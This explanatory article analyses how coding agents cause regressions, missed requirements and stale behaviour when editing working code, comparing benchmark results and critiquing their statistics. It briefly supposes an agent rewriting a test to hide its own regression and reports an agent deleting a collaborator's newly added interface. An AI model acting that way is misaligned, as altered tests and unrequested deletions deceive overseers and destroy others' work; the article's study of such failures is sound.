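# Regressions and missed requirements when coding agents change working code

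## What an agent must add, change, remove and keep

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and look at the results. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. A user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent works on the files of a software project until it reports that it has finished. The files and the environment in which the software runs make up the agent's workspace. One instruction and the agent's response to it make up a round, which some researchers call a request, a stage, an event or a checkpoint. Rounds usually follow one another in the same workspace, so each round starts from the work the agent did in earlier ones, including any mistakes.

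Coding agents are often told to change software that already works. The agent must then make the change and leave everything unrelated to it intact, and the second task is usually larger. According to InformIT's *Changing Software and Legacy Code*, a book chapter for working programmers, nearly every edit changes a little behaviour and must preserve much more, and the programmer often does not know how much of that behaviour is at risk.

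Programmers protect existing behaviour with automated tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and checks the result against the right answer. A unit test covers something small, such as a single function. A project's tests form its test suite. An engineer at Google may run thousands of tests on an average workday.

A regression is behaviour that worked before an edit and no longer does, though the requirements still include it. Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change, a practice much older than coding agents. Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month*, as quoted on a Simon Fraser University course page, that after each fix one should in theory rerun every earlier test, in case the fix has damaged the system in some obscure way. He added that this is very costly, and much later research has tried to reduce the cost. *Regression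 Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2007) surveys methods for dropping redundant tests, selecting the tests relevant to a given change, and ordering tests to expose faults early.

Rerunning the old suite is a good safeguard as long as the old tests are right. Whether they stay right depends on the instruction.

### Kinds of instruction

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of graded tasks) that labels changes as extensions, corrections or conflicts. An extension adds behaviour and leaves existing behaviour as it was. A correction adjusts established behaviour without overturning a core assumption of the software. A conflict overturns a core assumption, so the agent must remove earlier behaviour and replace it.

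A failure report is a message in which a user says that behaviour already requested does not work. Unlike a correction, it does not change what the software is supposed to do, though in both cases the user is unhappy with what the software does.

The everyday terms "bug fix" and "feature" obscure these distinctions. In an example from InformIT, a manager wants the company logo moved from the left of a web page to the right. The manager may call this a fix and the developer may call it a feature, but what matters for testing is that the edit adds a logo on the right and removes one from the left.

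### An invented example: the delivery fee

Suppose an online shop charges 5 for delivery but delivers orders of 50 or more for free. Three tests check that delivery costs 5 for an order of 20 and nothing for orders of 50 and 80. The owner sends a coding agent three instructions, one after another.

The extension adds express delivery for a flat 12, regardless of the order's value. The correction charges the standard fee on an order of exactly 50, so only orders above 50 ship free. The conflict replaces the price-based standard fee with one based on weight, charging 4 for parcels up to 2 kg and 9 for heavier ones, and leaves express at 12.

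| Instruction | Tests added | Tests rewritten | Tests retired | Tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension: express delivery for 12 | Express order of 20 pays 12; express order of 80 pays 12 | None | None | Standard orders of 20, 50 and 80 |
| Correction: an order of exactly 50 pays | Standard order of 50.01 pays nothing | Standard order of 50 pays 5 (before: nothing) | None | Standard orders of 20 and 80; both express tests |
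| Conflict: standard fee by weight | Standard 1 kg parcel pays 4; standard 2 kg parcel pays 4 | Standard order of 80 now weighs 3 kg and pays 9 (before: nothing) | Standard orders of 20, 50 and 50.01 | Both express tests |

The correction moves a boundary within the old scheme, in which the fee depends on the price, while the conflict discards that scheme. Some changes are harder to classify. If the owner had abolished free delivery, one reader might call it a correction and another a conflict, so a benchmark's labels for such cases depend on its builders' judgement.

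Suppose the owner writes after the correction, "Orders of exactly 50 are still going free." This is a failure report. The requirement and the test at 50 are still right, and only the code is wrong. If the owner had sent nearly the same complaint before the correction, that message would have been the correction, and the agent would have had to change both the code and the test. The agent can't tell a failure report from a correction by the wording alone; it also needs to know what the owner had asked for up to then.

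The agent can also fail at each instruction. For the extension, suppose the agent adds an "express" button to the checkout page but never connects it to the fee calculation, so an express order of 20 is charged 5. All three old tests still pass. This is a missed requirement, meaning required behaviour that the agent's code does not implement. It is also a new-capability failure, because the behaviour is newly requested.

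The correction is a small edit that changes the condition for free delivery from a total of "50 or more" to "more than 50". If the agent instead raises the threshold from 50 to 51, an order of exactly 50 is charged for delivery, as the owner wanted, and the tests at 20 and 80 also pass. But an order of 50.50, which had free delivery before and should still have it, is now charged 5. Of the tests in the table, only the added one at 50.01 catches this regression.

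When handling the conflict, the agent might write a correct weight calculation but leave in the old line that sets the fee to zero above 50. Cheap parcels are then charged the right fee by weight, but a 3 kg order worth 80 still ships free. This is stale behaviour, meaning old behaviour that remains after an instruction has replaced it. The rewritten test at 80 catches this fault by combining a heavy parcel with a high price. If every new test had used a cheap parcel, the suite would have passed with the old rule still in effect.

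The categories overlap. Shipping the heavy parcel free also misses a requirement, since shipping it should cost 9, and the label "stale" adds the reason. A regression also leaves required behaviour missing, and only the history distinguishes it from behaviour that never worked. If express delivery costs the wrong amount after the conflict, that is a regression only if the amount was right before.

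Yoo and Harman write S for the specifications of a program's current version and S′ for those of the next. The agent must add what is only in S′, remove what is only in S, and keep what is in both. A failure report leaves the specifications unchanged, so S′ equals S. An extension only adds specifications. A correction or a conflict removes some, and stale behaviour can arise only in these two cases.

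### Why "keep all tests passing" stops being enough

After an extension, the agent can simply write tests for the new behaviour and keep every old test passing. This rule has exceptions because it is hard to add behaviour without changing any existing behaviour. A test that counted the delivery options on the shop's checkout page, for instance, would fail once express delivery appeared. The extension in the example, however, leaves every old test valid.

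After the correction, an agent cannot follow the rule and also do what the owner asked. The old test at 50 passes only if the fee is zero, but the owner now wants a fee of 5, so the agent must change that test to carry out the instruction. Once agents may change tests, however, a passing suite is weaker evidence that the code works. The agent that set the threshold at 51 could hide its regression by also changing the test at 50.01.

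Google also advises its engineers that an existing test should need editing only when they change the system's existing behaviour, not when they reorganise code, fix bugs or add features. When an old test fails after an edit, the edit may have caused a regression, the requirement may have changed and left the test obsolete, or the test may be brittle. Google calls a test brittle if it fails after a harmless, unrelated change, typically because it depended on the code's internal structure. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that agents must likewise tell an invalid test from a valid one that has found a regression. It recommends that long-running evaluations keep a history of test edits and check behaviour independently of the suite the agent maintains.

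Software testers have long faced this problem. Yoo and Harman credit Leung and White with the first systematic treatment, which separates "progressive" regression testing, where the specification changes, from "corrective" regression testing, where it does not. The names can mislead, because a failure report calls for corrective testing, while a correction such as the fee at exactly 50 changes the specification and so calls for progressive testing. Yoo and Harman also observe that later work on selecting and reusing tests dealt largely with the corrective case. Many of the classical techniques therefore assume that the old tests are still right.

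A test can become obsolete without failing. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. A developer changed one method so that certain elements would appear on indented new lines. Some existing tests failed because the output had changed. Another test still passed because it stripped out line breaks before comparing, so it no longer checked the formatting it was meant to. Shang and colleagues call such a test stale. The term here refers to a fault in the test suite, not to stale behaviour in the software. The developer rewrote that test to compare the formatted output directly and added a new one for cases that no test had covered.

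Shang and colleagues then gave 314 code changes of this sort, from ten Java projects, to seven combinations of agent and model, and asked each to find the tests that needed attention. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of affected tests an agent found with the share of its picks that were right. Overall scores fell between 45.7% and 49.4%. The average for stale tests was about 36%, the lowest of the three types. The agents mostly ran the suite and repaired what failed, which doesn't reveal stale tests because they still pass.

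### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

To grade an agent's edit, researchers need one set of tests for the new behaviour and another for the old. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual names for these tests in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects, and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of its code. A test that fails before the change and passes after it is called a fail-to-pass test, and it shows that the new behaviour exists. They kept only pull requests that had at least one such test and that installed and ran, which left 2,294 tasks. A median of 51 other tests per task check that earlier functionality still works.

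OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a cleaned-up subset of the SWE-bench tasks, explains how pass-to-pass tests catch regressions. These tests pass both before and after the human developer's change, so if one fails after the agent's edit, the agent has broken something. The agent receives the issue and the code but not the tests, and it succeeds only if it passes both the pass-to-pass tests and the tests that check whether the issue is fixed.

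In the shop's correction, the rewritten test at 50 is fail-to-pass, and the tests at 20, 80 and 50.01 and the two express tests are pass-to-pass. The old test at 50 passes before a correct edit and fails after it, so it is in neither set and isn't used for grading. The benchmark's builders have already used a known correct solution to separate obsolete tests from valid ones, but an agent working on a real project has no such solution.

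Later benchmarks have kept the division and used it to sort failures. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) records a silent miss when a request's own tests fail, and a regression when a previously passing test fails after the request. It counts tests that were already failing when the request arrived separately, so that they are not mistaken for new regressions. *TensorBench* (2026), which has agents work on a framework for numerical computing, sorts failed attempts by whether any pre-existing test broke. The share of failures with a regression ranged from 44.1% for Codex 5.3 to 65.4% for Gemini 3.1. The agents' own tests could be a poor guide to whether an attempt had succeeded. In 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failures, at least 90% of the tests it had written passed.

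Stale behaviour has no separate set of tests. A fail-to-pass test catches it only if someone chose an input for which the old and new rules give different results, such as the heavy, expensive parcel.

Both sets can also mislead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. That failure would be counted as a missed requirement, although the requirement was never stated. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

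Pass-to-pass tests can, conversely, undercount regressions, because they cover only what someone thought to test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* does not measure damage to untested behaviour, so the true share of regressions is probably higher than the share it reports. *SWE-Shift* (2026) describes a case from Django, a framework for building websites. While an agent was working on an issue, a collaborator added a new programming interface to the same workspace. The agent used the interface at first, then deleted it while fixing the original issue. All 39 original tests passed because none of them covered the new interface, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work detected the deletion.

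When a task runs over several rounds, someone has to sort the tests again in each one. Cumulative tests cover every requirement still in force, from the first round to the current one. For the shop after the conflict, these are the two express tests and the three weight tests, without the old price tests. Researchers can run cumulative tests on the workspace the agent has built up over the rounds, often with fail-stop scoring, which ends a run at its first failed round and gives later rounds no credit. They can also start the agent from a reference state, a workspace in which a known correct solution has completed all the earlier rounds. An agent that starts the weight-based change from a reference state inherits the correct threshold of 50, but one that continues in its own workspace may inherit the mistaken 51.

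## How failures divide under extension, correction and conflict instructions

For EvoCode-Bench (May 2026), Shen and colleagues tested 13 language models, assigned a cause to each failure, and reported the causes separately for extension, correction and conflict instructions. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether the kind of instruction affects the kind of failure.

### How the benchmark works

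EvoCode-Bench contains 26 tasks, each with 5 to 15 rounds, for a total of 227 rounds. In half the tasks, the agent builds a new system step by step. In the others, it moves old software to a new design, improves qualities such as speed and security, or revises the software's basic assumptions. Every task has at least one correction and one conflict, and 110 rounds have one or both labels.

Each run takes place in one Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The agent works on the first instruction until it signals that it has finished, and then the cumulative tests run. If they all pass, the agent receives the next instruction in the same container and session. Scoring is fail-stop, so a single failed check ends the run. All 13 models used the same prompt and the same harness, the program that connects a model to its tools.

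The tests run the software and check its behaviour, not how the agent organised the code, because correct programs can be structured differently. Two reviewers checked each task, and the reference solution had to pass every round.

### Fifteen rounds of work on a data pipeline

In one released task, the agent builds `dpipe`, a command-line program in Go. The program reads tables of data, validates and transforms them, and must write the same bytes every time it gets the same input. Round 1 asks for this basic program. The table shows six of the later rounds.

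| Round | Labels | Behaviour that changes | Behaviour that the agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Extension, correction | Linear filling at boundaries; z-score normalisation | More profiling; a `drift` command |
| 5 | Extension, conflict | SHA-256 checksums in separate files become BLAKE2b-256 checksums in the manifest | A `lineage` command |
| 7 | Extension, correction | Directory scans no longer count as inputs in lineage records | A transform for time series |
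| 10 | Extension, conflict | The manifest field `blake2b` becomes two fields, `checksum` and `algorithm` | A `reconcile` command that compares two manifests |
| 12 | Extension, correction | Normalisation uses the min-max method when the user names none | A transform that rounds numbers |
| 15 | Extension, conflict | Hashes of snapshot rows change from MD5 to SHA-256 | A transform that adds a constant tag |

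A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes when the file does. Before round 5, `dpipe` writes SHA-256 checksums into "sidecar" files. Round 5 switches to a different algorithm, BLAKE2b-256, and moves the checksums into the manifest, a file of records about the pipeline's data. The agent must write the new checksums, make the `verify` command use them, and stop producing sidecar files. Round 10 replaces the `blake2b` field in the record with `checksum` and `algorithm` fields. An agent that adds the new fields but leaves `blake2b` beside them has made only part of the change and kept stale behaviour.

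A smaller correction in round 12 requires `dpipe` to use min-max normalisation from then on whenever the user omits the normalisation method or leaves it empty. Min-max normalisation rescales a column of numbers so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. An agent that handles the omitted method but not the empty one has applied half the correction.

By round 15, the instruction includes only a new hash and a new transform, but the tests cover every requirement still in force. An agent can carry out both requests and still fail because its edits brought back the sidecar files or undid the new default for normalisation.

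Each label describes a whole round, and all six rounds in the table also add something, so a failure on a conflict round may be unrelated to the conflict. For example, an agent that moves the checksums correctly in round 5 but gets the `lineage` command wrong fails a conflict round because of its extension. The labels also depend on the builders' judgement. They classed renaming a manifest field as a conflict and changing the default normalisation as a correction, though both replace old behaviour.

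Sometimes the agent must keep the old behaviour available after a conflicting instruction. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a blog summary of the benchmark, describes a task in which the agent writes `buildctl`, a tool that runs the steps of a software build. In round 1, independent steps must continue after one step fails. In round 5, `buildctl` must start no new steps after a failure, and a new `--keep-going` option must restore the old behaviour. If the agent deletes the old logic, the option won't work.

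### Scores and results

Shen and colleagues report two main scores, one of which is MT@4. Each model attempts a task four times, and a round earns credit if at least one attempt passes it. An attempt ends at its first failure, so a task's score is the share of its rounds that the longest attempt passed. If four attempts at a ten-round task pass 3, 0, 5 and 2 rounds, the task scores 50%. MT@4 is the average score over the 26 tasks.

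SR (single round) is the share of the 227 rounds that the agent passes when it attempts each round once, starting from the reference state.

| Model | MT@4 (%) | SR (%) | Tasks completed in at least one of four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
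| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 1.9 | 23.8 | 0.0 |

SR was 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4 for all 13 models except MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Opus 4.6 had the highest SR but came third on MT@4. The average pass rate across all models in the multi-round runs fell from 46.7% at round 1 to 21.3% at round 5 and 7.7% at round 10, though only five tasks reach round 10. SR stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, so the later instructions were not much harder in themselves.

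Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the state of the agent's own workspace, and report that models could solve 57.0% of the failed multi-round records from the reference state. But fail-stop scoring would produce a gap even if the agent's workspace were always as good as the reference. If an agent can carry out every round of a ten-round task except round 4, its SR on that task is 90% but its MT@4 is 30%, because the run ends at round 4 and the agent never tries the last six rounds. Allowing four attempts raises MT@4, which narrows the gap. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much damage agents do to their own code.

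The strongest models in the study are also no longer new. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tests four later Claude models, released between May and September 2026: Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The scores in the table are best read as a record of spring 2026, and the mix of failures may have changed since.

### Requirements kept in project documents

In four of the tasks, the lasting requirements are in a file inside the project, such as a specification or an AGENTS.md file (standing instructions for coding agents). An instruction may be only a notice that the file has changed, so the agent has to read the file to find out how. The models averaged 50.1 on MT@4 for these tasks, and Opus 4.6 completed all four. The average was 20.9 on the 16 tasks where a detailed first request is followed by terse ones, and 20.7 on the six where every instruction is a detailed specification.

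A written record of the current requirements could plausibly help an agent that would otherwise have to piece them together from a long conversation. However, no task appears both with and without its document. The document-based tasks were also shorter, averaging about 8 rounds, compared with 9 for the tasks with terse follow-ups and 10 for the fully specified ones. Shen and colleagues consider four tasks too few for a causal conclusion.

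*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* nevertheless attributes the difference to keeping a requirements document, which it says "more than doubled" agents' success rate. But the benchmark's builders supplied those documents, so the agents did not choose to keep them. Testing whether the documents help would require running the same tasks twice, once with the requirements in a file and once with them only in the conversation.

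### The failure shares

The next table gives the causes of failure by round label. An environment failure is when a problem such as a broken build or a missing package stopped the tests from exercising the software. The last column is the share of missed requirements divided by the share of regressions.

| Label of the failed round | Missed requirement | Regression | Stale behaviour | Environment or tooling | Missed requirements per regression |
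|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | 90.1% | 2.4% | Label not used | 6.5% | 37.5 |
| Correction | 84.8% | 11.2% | Label not used | Not given | 7.6 |
| Conflict | 72.3% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 6.4% | 11.3 |

Regressions make up 11.2% of the failures on correction rounds, compared with 2.4% on extension rounds. Missed requirements are far more common on both, with between seven and eight for every regression on correction rounds.

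These percentages probably come from modest numbers of failures. The conflict figures match 34 missed requirements, 3 regressions, 7 cases of stale behaviour and 3 environment failures, out of 47. No smaller total gives all four percentages, though a larger one could. The same arithmetic gives at least 125 failures for correction rounds, 14 of them regressions, and at least 292 for extension rounds, 7 of them regressions. If the conflict total really is 47, one more regression would raise that share by about two points, so the 6.4% is too imprecise to establish whether conflicts cause more regressions than extensions or fewer than corrections. The failures are also not independent, since up to 52 attempts (13 models, four each) could fail at the same difficult round.

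First rounds explain part of the difference in regression share between extensions and corrections. The first instruction is normally an extension, and an agent that fails it can't have broken anything from an earlier round, so these failures lower the regression share only for extensions. They would have to make up nearly 79% of all extension failures to explain the whole difference, but in the benchmark's run records, only about 32% of failing runs first failed in the opening fifth of a task. So some of the difference probably remains when first rounds are excluded.

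The table gives shares of failures, so working out the chance that a round will fail in a particular way also requires knowing how often that kind of round fails. In rounds 1 to 3, the pass rates were 43.2% for extensions, 31.9% for corrections and 25.0% for conflicts.

### How far to trust the labels

A language model assigned a primary cause to each failed round. The researchers gave it the current and earlier instructions, the round's labels, the test output, and excerpts from the test script and the reference solution. It could choose one of the four causes in the table, "context loss" (the agent ignored earlier files or corrections), or "unknown". The researchers left unknown and low-confidence answers out of the percentages and checked all the others against the test output and the record of the agent's actions.

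The reviewers also independently relabelled 50 failures from the single-round runs and agreed with the model on all 50. That is a good result, but it doesn't cover the multi-round failures summarised in the table. For those, the reviewers were confirming labels the model had already proposed, which makes agreement easier.

Other researchers have found such labels harder to agree on. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), four people independently labelled 384 coding failures, using definitions they had refined over several rounds of practice. All four agreed on 277 (72%), and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.799. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, two language models labelled the same 275 failures and chose the same cause for only 55%, with a kappa of 0.47. Those two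 schemes had more labels (17 in the second), and four people have more chances to disagree than two, but perfect agreement on 50 cases is still unusual enough that a second team should repeat the check on the multi-round failures.

The overlap between the definitions is a bigger problem than the agreement rate. Shen and colleagues call a requirement missed if the code lacks behaviour that is "newly required or still required", which also covers regressions. If the manifest in the data-pipeline task has the right `algorithm` field after round 10 but loses it in round 12, the failure is both a regression and a missed requirement.

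This overlap matters because scoring is fail-stop, so an agent reaches a round only by passing all the tests of the previous one. If a test carried over unchanged now fails, the agent's latest edit has almost certainly broken something. A "still required" failure can be something other than a regression only if the earlier tests did not cover the behaviour. The 84.8% and 90.1% may therefore include some regressions, and the shares labelled as regressions may be too low. Comparing each failed check with its result one round earlier would settle most of these cases without relying on judgement.

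Context loss also overlaps with regression. Shen and colleagues give an example of context loss in which corrected details, such as the default normalisation, disappear in later edits. If the correction had worked until then, losing it is also a regression.

The definition of stale behaviour has a larger effect, because the label applies only when a conflict round has replaced earlier behaviour. If an agent ignores the correction in round 12 and `dpipe` keeps using the old default, the benchmark labels the failure "missed requirement", even though an instruction had replaced that default. Correction rounds therefore have no stale behaviour by definition, and the table can't show whether agents leave old behaviour in place more often after conflicts than after corrections.

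The definition also accounts for most of the apparent drop in missed requirements on conflict rounds. If stale behaviour counted as missed there, as it does on correction rounds, the conflict share would be 87.2%, between the 84.8% for corrections and the 90.1% for extensions. On these figures, the three kinds of instruction differ little in how often a failure comes from not carrying out the current requirements, though conflict rounds have a separate name for cases where the old behaviour is still visible. Shen and colleagues instead conclude that conflicts expose a qualitatively different set of failures.

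The finding that missed requirements outnumber regressions is harder to overturn by relabelling. For the two to be equal, about 43% of the failures labelled as missed on correction rounds would have to be regressions, and about 49% on extension rounds. Since the researchers checked every label, that many errors seem unlikely within this benchmark. The finding may not carry over to other benchmarks, though. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which uses newer models and finer labels, regressions are 44% of first failures and 28% of all failures.

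### Stronger and weaker agents

Shen and colleagues also sort the models into three tiers by MT@4. The top tier is Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, the middle tier is the next four models, and the lower tier is the last six. Of the lower-tier runs that failed, 57.4% failed in the first fifth of the task, compared with 29.4% in the middle tier and 14.4% in the top tier. Lower-tier agents therefore reach few of the later corrections and conflicts. Almost all their failures are missed requirements, but this is little evidence of how they would handle a conflict.

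In the top tier, regressions made up 6 of the 17 failures at round 2 (35%). Shen and colleagues link this to the first corrections, which make agents edit code they have just written. In the middle tier, stale behaviour first appeared at round 5, where it caused 5 of the 22 failures (23%). By then, more conflict instructions have replaced earlier behaviour, so there is more old behaviour that an agent can fail to remove. Both explanations are reasonable, but with so few failures, one or two difficult tasks could have produced either pattern.

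The paper reports that missed requirements make up 87–90% of failures in every tier, which leaves at most 13% for all other causes combined. It also gives stale behaviour as 28.6% of mid-tier failures, but that figure can't be a share of all failures in the tier.

The text gives no denominator for the 28.6%. It may refer only to late rounds, because the same sentence gives regressions as 18.2% of top-tier failures "at advanced rounds". Both percentages could come from small counts, since 2 of 7 is 28.6% and 2 of 11 is 18.2%. The 28.6% could instead be a share of the failures that remain after excluding missed requirements, in which case stale behaviour would cause at most about 4% of all mid-tier failures. On either reading, the middle tier fails mainly through missed requirements, like the other two.

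The blog post *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* attributes the 87–90% to the weakest agents alone. It presents the 28.6% as an average share of all mid-tier failures and says the share peaked at round 5, but the share at round 5 was 23%, below that average. The post also uses the 35% to argue that regressions are "the real bottleneck" for coding agents, but that figure describes six failures by three models at a single round.

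## Whether corrections are harder than extensions

Corrections and conflicts appear harder than extensions in the early pass rates, but those rates cover only the first three rounds. Shen and colleagues also report rates for middle and late rounds separately, to avoid comparing late corrections with opening extensions. The last column below is the approximate average for all rounds in the group, calculated from the paper's round-by-round figures.

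| Rounds | Extension | Correction | Conflict | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 43.2% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 37% |
| 4 to 6 | 23.9% | 24.3% | 24.5% | 21% |
| 7 onward | 17.2% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 15% |

In the first three rounds, the pass rate is 11 points lower for corrections than for extensions, and 18 points lower for conflicts. The three types are within a point of each other in rounds 4 to 6, and extensions lead by only about two points after that. Shen and colleagues conclude that revising a requirement adds difficulty beyond the effect of coming later in the task, but nearly all the support for this comes from the first three rounds.

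### What the pass rates measure

These rates follow the same rule as MT@4, so a round also counts as failed when all four attempts stopped before reaching it. The pass rate at round 5 therefore depends mostly on the results of rounds 1 to 4.

This makes differences between types hard to see in later rounds. The average pass rate is 22.8% at round 4 and 21.3% at round 5, so about 93% of the model and task pairs that got through round 4 also got through round 5. If a correction at round 5 doubled the risk of failure from 7% to 14%, the pass rate would fall only from 21.2% to 19.6%. The near-equal rates in the middle rounds are therefore weak evidence that corrections are no longer harder.

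The early gap has a different problem, because average pass rates fall within rounds 1 to 3, from 46.7% at round 1 to 36.4% at round 2 and 26.9% at round 3. The first instruction is an extension in both tasks whose labels the paper prints. If that holds for all 26 tasks, the easy first round raises the early pass rate only for extensions.

The average for rounds 2 and 3 alone is 31.7%, almost the same as the 31.9% for early corrections. The 25.0% for early conflicts is close to the round 3 average. Corrections may therefore have passed about as often as other rounds in the same position. But if most corrections came at round 2, their pass rate was about 4 points below that round's average.

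How much of the gap remains depends on how many extensions are in rounds 2 and 3, which the published figures do not give. Position alone could explain the extensions' 43.2% pass rate only if about 8 of those 52 rounds were extensions. If half were, those extensions passed about 40% of the time, still 8 points more often than corrections. The true difference in these early rounds could be close to zero or most of what the table shows.

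### Failures that models could avoid from a reference state

In a second comparison, Shen and colleagues took each round that a model failed in the multi-round runs and checked whether the same model had passed it in the single-round test, which starts from the reference state.

| Type of failed round | Failed records | Solvable from the reference state |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 3,100 | 73.5% |
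| Conflict | 1,893 | 67.1% |
| Extension | 8,317 | 59.4% |
| All records | 21,234 | 57.0% |

They suggest that corrections and conflicts depend especially on the quality of the agent's earlier work, because the agent must change behaviour it has already built. That is plausible, but given the counts, these percentages may not be able to show it.

The table's total of 21,234 failures is too large to be a count of rounds that agents tried and failed, because thirteen models making four attempts at each of 227 rounds gives at most 11,804 round attempts, including passes. Part of the excess probably comes from interrupted runs. The log has 3,657 execution records for only 1,352 planned runs, and according to the paper, these records include resumed and fragmented runs.

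The rest seems to come from rounds that never ran. Under fail-stop scoring, a run can have only one round that the agent tried and failed. The paper's breakdown of where runs first failed covers 3,342 failing runs, so at most about 16% of the 21,234 records can be failed attempts.

A separate analysis of how much text the agents produced supports the same conclusion. It covers 699 passes and 54 failures at round 6. Only runs that pass round 6 go on to round 7, so roughly 700 runs at most should have reached round 7, yet the comparison with the reference state has 2,931 failed records for that round. The two analyses are much closer at round 1, which every run attempts, with 723 and 886 failures. The simplest explanation, inferred from the published totals, is that the comparison counts every round after a run's first failure as another failure.

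If it is right, most of the records provide little evidence about inherited code. Suppose an agent fails round 2 and its run ends. The correction at round 6 is then logged as a failure, and if the model passes round 6 from the reference state, the correction counts as a solvable failure in the comparison. But the agent never attempted that correction in its own workspace, so nobody knows whether its earlier code would have caused trouble. If most of the rounds were unattempted, the percentage is close to an ordinary single-round pass rate. The 73.5% might then mean that corrections are fairly easy when the code is sound, perhaps because many of them are small edits.

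The opening rounds also distort the comparison. At round 1 the reference state is the task's starting state, so the single-round test is another attempt under the same conditions. Models passed it in 15.0% of the 886 round 1 failures. If all those records belong to the extension group, removing them raises the extension figure from 59.4% to about 64.7%. The gap with corrections then shrinks from 14 points to 9, and the gap with conflicts from 8 points to 2.

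The comparison by type also seems to leave out many records. The three groups add up to 13,310, so at least 7,924 of the 21,234 records are in none of them. All three groups' percentages are above the overall 57.0%, which confirms that some records are missing. If no record is in two groups, about 46% of the missing ones were solvable.

The groups may contain only rounds with a single label, and the missing records may be rounds that combine an extension with a correction or a conflict. If so, about 55.5% of all failed correction and conflict rounds were solvable, compared with 59.4% for pure extensions, which would reverse the order reported in the paper. The paper does not say which records are missing, so this shows only how much the result depends on them.

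The pass rates for rounds 4 to 6 are similarly odd, since all three types are above the 21% average for those rounds. Overlapping labels can cause this if rounds with several labels pass more often than rounds with one. Another possible explanation is that some rounds are missing there too.

### Mixed instructions and unequal tasks

Even with clean counts, the three types would differ in more than the kind of change, because revisions often come with an extension, as in the `dpipe` task. The paper's sample task file labels its five rounds as extension, extension with correction, conflict, conflict with extension, and extension. A lower pass rate for mixed rounds could reflect the greater amount of work.

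The benchmark's builders also chose where to place each type. Corrections require earlier behaviour to correct and conflicts require an assumption to overturn, so both tend to come after a task has accumulated some code. Shen and colleagues warn that the types are not randomly assigned and vary with round position and task content.

The three tasks built around changing specifications show how task content can affect the figures. Their later rounds overturn core assumptions, so they are a likely source of conflicts. Seven of the 13 models scored zero on all three tasks, meaning none of their attempts passed even the first round. Every conflict in those tasks therefore counts as a failure for those seven models, even though they were never given the conflicting instruction.

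Weak agents usually stop early, so the results for late corrections come mainly from strong agents on tasks they found manageable. Comparing only attempted rounds would exclude the failures recorded for unattempted rounds, but it would not remove this selection effect. A fair comparison would also have to match the model, the task and the position of the round.

### Step-by-step tasks that mostly add requirements

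Two other studies give models instructions in stages, and both find that the models do worse than they do with better starting conditions. These results are relevant to corrections only if the instructions revise something that came before.

*SR-Eval* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to split each finished programming problem into a core requirement and a series of follow-ups that add features, handle unusual inputs or refine the design. It has 443 tasks in Python and Java, each with two to five rounds. The pipeline arranges the follow-ups in a "conflict-free" order, and the finished program must satisfy the whole original problem, so a follow-up rarely has to withdraw an earlier requirement.

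A few follow-ups do change earlier behaviour. In one task, round 3 adds a function that lists the files in a directory, and round 4 modifies it, and the tests check that it leaves out files in subdirectories. That looks like a correction in the sense used here. But Zhan and colleagues do not report results by kind of change, so their scores mostly reflect additive work.

The 11 models tested wrote code directly, without an agent's tools. Each model worked once from its own earlier code and once from reference code, and continued to the next round even after a failure. The scores below are for Qwen3-Coder on tasks that ask for a single piece of Java code.

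| Earlier code | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 70.9% | 59.3% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 47.7% |
| Reference | 70.3% | 69.2% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 66.1% |

Over five rounds, the score falls by 23 points when the model works from its own code, but only slightly when it works from reference code. Fail-stop scoring cannot explain the 23-point drop, because the model attempted every round. Mostly additive instructions can therefore produce a large gap between a model's own code and reference code, so the similar gap in EvoCode-Bench does not necessarily come from corrections and conflicts.

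The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The two rows should match at round 1, when there is no earlier code, and for this model they nearly do. But for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode, the two round 1 scores on the equivalent Python tasks were 46.5% and 52.1%, so chance alone can produce a difference of more than five points. Reference code may also help for reasons other than being correct. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the reference code and the tests, so the code could reveal names and output formats that the tests expect.

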